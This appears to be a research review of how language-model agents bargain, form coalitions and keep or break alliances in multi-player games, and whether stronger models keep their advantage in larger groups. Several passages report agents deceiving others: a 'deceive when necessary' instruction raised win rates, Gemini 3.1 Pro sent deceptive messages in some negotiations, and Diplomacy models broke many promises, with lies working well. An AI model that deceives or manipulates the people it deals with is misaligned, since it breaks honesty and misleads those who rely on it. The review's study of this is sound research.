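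In a group of identical agents, an agent that gives away value as the proposer can get it back when others propose. Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o might lose much more by being generous to a tougher opponent, but they never put different kinds of players in the same group. The models they tested are from 2024, and the agents couldn't send messages.

Proposers can't choose their partners, so the fact that every trade leaves one player out isn't evidence about exclusion. The results are more informative about focal points. People's offers clustered around one chip for one chip, although two chips could differ greatly in value. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made one-for-one offers about 90% of the time. As with the lottery tickets in Roth's experiments, equal numbers were a natural agreement even when the values were unequal. A player who knows what the chips are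 worth to the others could use this to propose trades that look fair but favour one side.

### Coalitions that agents say they would keep

In the studies so far, researchers fixed the group and the agents looked for a deal. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, instead let agents form their own coalitions. They describe this as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own coalition. An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to join another coalition or be on its own.

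Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable arrangement. Suppose A wants to work with B, but B wants to work alone. B leaves if they are together, and A joins B if they are apart. Nash stability assumes that A can join without B's permission, so it doesn't suit bargaining well, where a coalition usually has to agree to admit a new member. If B could refuse, staying apart would be stable.

In the experiment, six agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 formed teams to answer questions. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one agent could change teams. An episode counted as stable if every agent eventually preferred to stay. When the agents were asked directly for their preferences, 41.8% of episodes were stable, compared with 58.4% when they reasoned step by step. The rate rose to 73.2% when the prompt also told them to compare skills, likely performance and coordination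 costs.

Guo and colleagues measured stability from agents' stated preferences, asking each agent about every possible move and using the majority of three answers. They calculated payoffs with an assumed formula. It averages the team's best rating in each skill, subtracts a coordination penalty that grows with team size, and divides the result equally among the members.

Under this formula, no agent has a reason to form a team. In the paper's example, one agent has ratings of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40. Working alone, it earns their average of 0.46 minus a cost of 0.15, or 0.31. With a suitable partner, the pair's best ratings average 0.58, but the cost rises to 0.37, which leaves about 0.10 for each. The gap is larger for the six agents in the experiment. The least capable would earn 0.51 alone, while no pair could give its members more than 0.20 each. With these payoffs, the only Nash-stable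 arrangement is for all six agents to work alone.

Agents that formed a team and wanted to keep it weren't maximising the payoffs in the formula. The high stability rate shows that the longer prompt made agents' answers more consistent, but not that their coalitions would survive if the members had money at stake.

The equal division also prevents a stronger agent from bargaining for a larger share. If a capable agent has to share equally with weaker ones, it may want to leave. In a majority-rule game, by contrast, the weaker parties may leave it out because it demands too large a share for its vote. An experiment on how capability affects coalitions would have to let the agents negotiate both who belongs and how much each receives.

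### Alliances that nobody can enforce

Strategy games come closer to this, because agents choose their own partners and can abandon them later. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation and send troops to help an opponent. Players can make any agreement, but nothing forces them to keep it.

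O'Neill and colleagues tested how changing an agent's instructions or its access to negotiation affected its results across 162 starting positions. The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Talk to only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
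| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that couldn't make alliances was at a clear disadvantage. An agent that could talk to only one opponent had a smaller disadvantage, which could have been due to chance. Telling agents to bargain harder or deceive raised their win rate by about as much as banning negotiation lowered it, even though the underlying models stayed the same. How an agent handles alliances can therefore affect its results separately from its general ability.

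People also played 82 games, each against three agents. They won 41.5% of them, while the average agent won 22.0% from the same starting positions. People talked to an average of 1.94 opponents, compared with 1.60 for agents, and were more willing to attack those they had negotiated with. They promised military support in about one of every 16 deals, while agents did so in more than one of every three.

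Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games from those positions. It talked to about as many opponents as people did and was similarly willing to attack them, but it promised support even more often than the average agent, so tough bargaining was not the only way to win.

Repeated contact with one partner seems to have made agents more reliable. Those instructed to talk to only one opponent kept 77.0% of their agreements, up from 70.6%. These rates cover only the agent's own behavior, so they don't show whether its partner trusted it more. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning, but kept 77.7% of its agreements. People kept 65.4%, significantly less than Gemini but not significantly less than the average agent.

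The board game Diplomacy also tests whether allies keep their word. Seven players negotiate and then submit their moves at the same time, so an ally can break a promise before anyone can respond. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four models each play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. These four models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the share of promises broken, but four models are too few to rule one out.

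The models broke promises to cooperate actively most often. They broke 60–78% of promises to join an attack, but only 10–30% of promises to stay neutral. If two allies each kept a promise to attack 40% of the time, independently of each other, both would attack only 16% of the time. A coalition against a strong player could therefore fail even if every member had agreed to it. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged which promises were broken, and repeated judgments agreed 84% of the time.

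### Whether weaker agents unite against a stronger one

More capable models tended to do better in Diplomacy. Across 12 models playing France against the same weak opponents, the correlation between a model's Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) rating and its game score was 0.65. The score combines survival, territory and early victory, so it reflects tactical ability as well as skill at making alliances.

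One comparison suggests that negotiation can reduce a strong player's advantage. OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to attack players with whom it had good relations. If so, its own alliances held it back, without its opponents having to unite against it. But this explanation is based on just two models.

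Relations generally deteriorated as a power gained territory, as they would if the others saw the leader as a threat. However, Duffy and colleagues' text refers to the other powers' opinions of the growing player, while their graph's caption refers to that player's opinions of the others, so it is unclear which side was turning against the other. Worse ratings also don't show that players attacked the leader together. The other powers continued to rate o3 favourably even after it had built a large army.

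Duffy and colleagues also tested whether an isolated player could break up a coalition. They created a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then had different models try to improve Turkey's relations in one round of messages. Mistral-Small played all six opponents. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The researchers measured only how the opponents rated Turkey afterwards, not whether they stopped attacking it.

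The game in *Cooperate to Compete* makes it hard to identify a leader because players see only the territories they control or border and don't know one another's objectives. In one game, the Yellow player allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. This coalition targeted the wrong rival for Blue, since Yellow later betrayed Blue and won.

O'Neill and colleagues don't report in their main results how often players joined forces against whoever was ahead, but their win rates show that opposition didn't cancel a strong player's advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about 1.8 times the 25% of games that would be an equal share among four players. The other players may have tried to unite against it and failed, or may never have noticed that they needed to.

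## Whether a stronger model keeps its advantage as players are added

Every game in *Cooperate to Compete* had four players, so the results can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage would hold in a larger group. Joie Zhang varied the number of players in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a Princeton thesis from April 2026, and again in an ICML 2026 paper of the same name with Danqi Chen, Peter Henderson and Lewis Hammond. The paper covers more than 5,000 games, over 30 models and groups of up to ten agents. The two abstracts give the direction of the main results but not their size, and they include few details of how the games worked.

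### Three games and one measure of capability

In the item allocation game, agents divide a set of objects. In treaty bargaining, which the thesis calls diplomatic accord negotiation, they try to reach an accord. In participatory budgeting, they decide together how to fund shared projects.

LMArena Elo, Zhang's measure of capability, predicts how often people will prefer one model's answer to another's. If the first model's rating is d points higher, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a gap of 100 points and 76% for a gap of 200. The ratings don't test bargaining directly. The post *What is LMArena actually measuring* raises the possibility that they reward persuasiveness rather than intelligence. If so, highly rated models might bargain well because they are persuasive, and the results would reveal less about general ability.

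Zhang also varied how strongly the agents compete and found that more competition lowered their combined payoff. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller total available to them. Suppose A values a lamp at 10 and a rug at 2, while B values the lamp at 2 and the rug at 10. They can reach a combined payoff of 20 if A takes the lamp and B takes the rug. If both value the lamp at 10 and the rug at 2, they can reach at most 12.

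### What counts as an unfair share

The thesis's exploitation index compares an agent's result with what a fairness rule would give it, so that one scale can cover all three games. The abstract doesn't give the formula, and the term has no standard meaning. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, the exploitation index is the supplier's share of the surplus.

The fairness rule for item allocation and treaties is the Nash bargaining solution. This solution ignores coalitions, so an index that uses it as a baseline can mislead in larger groups. If two of three equally skilled agents outvote the third and take 50 points each, both get more than their Nash share of 33⅓, and the index would register exploitation even though no agent was stronger than another.

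For participatory budgeting, the rule is Lindahl cost sharing. Each party pays in proportion to its marginal benefit, which is what it gains from a little more of the shared good. Suppose A, B and C jointly fund a service that costs $12 an hour. Once it has run for h hours, another hour is worth 16 − h dollars to A, 14 − h to B and 12 − h to C. They should add hours until the combined value of another hour falls to its $12 cost, which happens at ten hours. Another hour is then worth $6 to A, $4 to B and $2 to C, so those are the hourly prices they pay. At those prices, each of them wants ten hours.

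| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of ten hours | $110 | $90 | $70 |
| Lindahl payment | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Gain with Lindahl payments | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Gain if each pays $40 | $70 | $50 | $30 |

Splitting the bill equally is an obvious focal point and sounds fairest, but here it gives A $20 more than the Lindahl rule does, at C's expense. An agent could therefore get more than its fair share just by proposing an equal split.

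A could also understate how much it wants the service. If A convinces the others that its values are the same as C's, the rule produces about 8.7 hours, and A pays only $3.33 per hour. A's true gain rises from $50 to about $72, while B's and C's gains fall to about $38 each. The group's total gain falls slightly because the service runs for too few hours.

### What more capable models gained

Zhang found that higher capability generally raised an agent's payoff in all three games. The conference paper also reports that some current models are already capable enough to move from fair play to exploitation.

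A party can end up with less when the other party switches to a stronger model, even if the total rises. Suppose two parties using weak models get 40 points each, out of a possible total of 100. One party then switches to a stronger model, and the total rises from 80 to 96. If that party takes 60, the other gets 36, which is 4 less than before.

The two works describe the treaty game differently. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and treaties, while participatory budgeting suffered more from failures to coordinate when resources were scarce. In the paper, treaty bargaining remained more stable across capability gaps than the other two games. These findings can both be true if stronger agents take more than a fair share of a treaty's benefits but the excess doesn't grow much as the capability gap widens.

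According to another version of the paper's abstract, the effect of capability became non-monotone at high competition, so moving to a better model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. If more agents want the same items, adding players makes the game more competitive, so a trend from mildly competitive two-party games might not continue in larger groups.

Giving a model more computation for reasoning didn't reliably improve its bargaining. Aharon and colleagues found much the same for focal points. The extra computation may help more if agents use it for a specific purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues explore using it to simulate the opponent in repeated negotiations in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*.

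### Two-party results that disagree

An advantage can persist in larger groups only if it exists in the first place, and studies of pairs don't agree about that.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. Stronger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers. The same pattern appeared within one family, Qwen2.5, across six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

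The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in a game where one agent has $100 and another tries to talk it into giving some away. When the agents most likely to inflate the imbalance were excluded, which agent held the money explained 22% of the variation in outcomes, while which agent asked for it explained 4%. Changing how the requests were framed had no detectable effect.

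Capable models may therefore be better at refusing bad deals than at talking others into them. That would help them most when a deal needs unanimous consent, since under majority rule the other agents can leave a stubborn one out.

In the supply-chain games of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, capability helped among models from the same company but predicted results poorly across companies. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5 mini got 35.2%. But Qwen's highly capable flagship kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen's. These differences between companies could distort a comparison based on Elo if the highest-rated models come mostly from companies whose models bargain hard.

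In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached the more negative conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. They used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. When people negotiated with each other, the median price was $230,000, the midpoint. When models negotiated with each other in ordinary language, the median ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

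I don't think this result contradicts Zhang's. Shah and colleagues tested four small OpenAI models, so the range of capability was narrow, and each model bargained only with a copy of itself. Any deal in the accepted range creates the same $10,000 surplus, so one copy's gain is the other's loss. The experiment can show that a model favours buyers or misjudges its position, but not whether it would beat a weaker model.

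The study is more informative about bargaining position. Shah and colleagues gave one side better alternatives and less time pressure, which should have moved the price in that side's favour. But when details of the house and local prices were included, o4-mini's median price was lower when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the buyer was strong ($235,000). Agents that get this backwards with one opponent seem unlikely to work out which players a coalition can do without.

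### What the thesis adds about larger groups

In the thesis, Zhang makes the preliminary claim that stronger agents stay ahead in larger groups and that focal points and coalitions are the cause.

The abstracts of the conference paper list the number of agents among the factors the researchers varied, but give no separate result for it. They don't mention focal points or coalitions either. The researchers may have left out an explanation based on these because it didn't hold up, or just because an abstract is short.

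Researchers can't tell from payoffs alone why a stronger model has an advantage. They would also need records of whose proposals groups settled on and who joined each coalition, and they would need to know how much of the advantage would remain without focal points or coalitions.

### How the same skill looks in a larger group

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tests models in a winner-take-all game with seven players. The agents, identified only by anonymised names, talk privately, make public pitches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. The study covers 999 games and 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 games it played, or 45%, while an equal share among seven players would be 14%.

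The weaker players could have united to vote GPT-5.5 out, but evidently didn't do so often enough to stop it. They may not have known whom to target, since they could judge the others only by how they played, not by their names.

Murphy estimates a skill score for each model by assuming its chance of winning equals its score divided by the sum of all players' scores. GPT-5.5's estimated score is 5.64. The table applies the same formula to groups of other sizes, giving every opponent a score of 1.

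| Players | Chance of winning | Equal-share multiple | Lead over the average opponent, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.7 | 70 |
| 3 | 74% | 2.2 | 61 |
| 7 | 48% | 3.4 | 40 |
| 10 | 39% | 3.9 | 32 |

The stronger agent is equally skilled in every row, and the formula includes no focal points or coalitions. Yet the agent's equal-share multiple more than doubles, while its lead falls by more than half. A rising multiple is therefore weak evidence that something about larger groups helps strong agents. To be better evidence of this, the multiple would have to rise faster than it would with a constant skill gap.

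The formula is only a rough guide to bargaining, where several agents can share the gains. Murphy also notes that a model's skill may depend on its opponents, which the formula rules out.

### Other reasons a stronger model might stay ahead

Four simpler explanations could also account for a persistent advantage. The table compares them with Zhang's two.

| Explanation | What should happen as players are added | What should reduce the advantage |
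|---|---|---|
| The stronger model speaks first | It stays ahead only if it keeps opening more often than the others | Choosing the opener at random |
| It makes fewer errors | Its advantage grows as more error-prone opponents join | Checking every offer for mistakes |
| Other agents share its model family | Its advantage grows if the new players are relatives | Using opponents from other companies |
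| It faces mostly weak opponents | Its equal-share multiple rises if all the new players are weak | Keeping the proportion of strong agents fixed |
| Its proposals become focal points | Its advantage grows if agreement becomes harder to find | Hiding who wrote each proposal, if authorship is what makes it stand out |
| It joins better coalitions | Its advantage grows if it has more partners to choose from | Requiring unanimity |

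Speaking order can change which bargainer looks stronger. In the bargaining games of *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of two-player economic games, people did considerably worse than models when moving second but significantly better when making the first offer. A study that tested people in only one position would have got the ranking wrong for the other. Speaking order was random in Agent Island, so it can't explain GPT-5.5's results there.

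Opponents' errors are a more serious rival explanation for a strong model's advantage in larger groups. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for flagships. Suppose each weak agent has an independent 19% chance of accepting a bad deal. With one weak opponent, a strong agent can profit from such a mistake in 19% of games. With four, at least one of them makes the mistake in 57% of games, and with nine, in 85%. The strong agent therefore has more chances to profit as weak opponents are added, even if it never steers the group or picks its partners well.

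Some errors hurt everyone instead, as GPT-3.5's arithmetic mistakes did in the six-party construction game. Errors can also exaggerate differences between models in games that aren't mainly about bargaining. In the Diplomacy games that Duffy and colleagues ran, models got 6–14% of their orders wrong, which would lose them territory however well they negotiated.

Some evidence suggests that models favour other models from the same provider. In Agent Island's final votes, voters from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support it. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic finalists. Since the names were hidden, the voters may have been responding to a familiar style of argument.

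This preference is probably too weak to explain GPT-5.5's record. Suppose two of the five voters in a final share its provider, and each voter would otherwise be equally likely to choose either finalist. If those two are each 15.7 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-5.5, its chance of winning the final rises from 50% to 62%. If it reached the final only as often as the average player, it would then win about 18% of its games, but it actually won 45%. The preference may also have influenced earlier votes, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's o4-mini won none of its 30 games.

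The mix of strong and weak agents could matter more. In the table of constant skill, one strong agent against nine weak ones gets 3.9 times an equal share. If five of the ten agents are strong, each of them gets 1.7 times an equal share, the same as a strong agent facing one weak opponent. Researchers could therefore find a growing advantage if they add only weak players, but no change if they keep half the group strong.

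Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) rules out two of these explanations, speaking order and model family. In a week-long market, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. In two of the market's four versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The software chose at random who acted next, and every agent was a Claude model.

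Opus kept an advantage even when agents had dozens of possible trading partners. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. But every deal was between two agents, and nobody could form a coalition.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. If agents are no better than their owners at noticing such a disadvantage, weaker parties will have trouble uniting against a stronger one. Agents that can see everyone's offers might find it easier.

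### A trading economy with mixed models

In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) tested mixed groups in a game closer to ordinary business. The game is based on the board game Sidereal Confluence and gives each player a different economy. Players start every turn short of resources they need for production, so they can all gain by trading. They negotiate in messages, make binding trades, turn their resources into more valuable ones, and then bid secretly for colonies and technologies.

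When every player ran on the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most and GPT-4o mini earned much less. GLM-4.7 did poorly despite being a recent model. Feng and colleagues then ran 20 games that mixed different models in the same group, with each model assigned to an economy at random. The stronger models generally remained competitive, but the ranking changed, so a model that does well with copies of itself can still lose ground to opponents that bargain harder.

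The random assignment makes it unlikely that the stronger models just had better economies. Agents could also reply at any time, so no model had a fixed place in the speaking order, although a faster one could reach a trading partner sooner. Twenty games are too few to rank the models precisely, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare groups of different sizes.

Errors clearly played a part. GPT-4o mini traded three units of Industry, with a listed value of 3, for one Ship with a listed value of 1. But Claude Opus 4 also offered double the listed value for a Ship. Players use Ships to bid in the auctions, so giving more than the listed value can sometimes make sense, but the agents described these trades as fair or favourable at face value.

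Even capable agents often bargained passively. In one game, an agent held a scarce resource that several others wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable, without countering or asking the others to bid. The final scores also depend on production, investment and auctions, so a stronger model could have finished ahead by running its economy better, even if it bargained no harder than anyone else.
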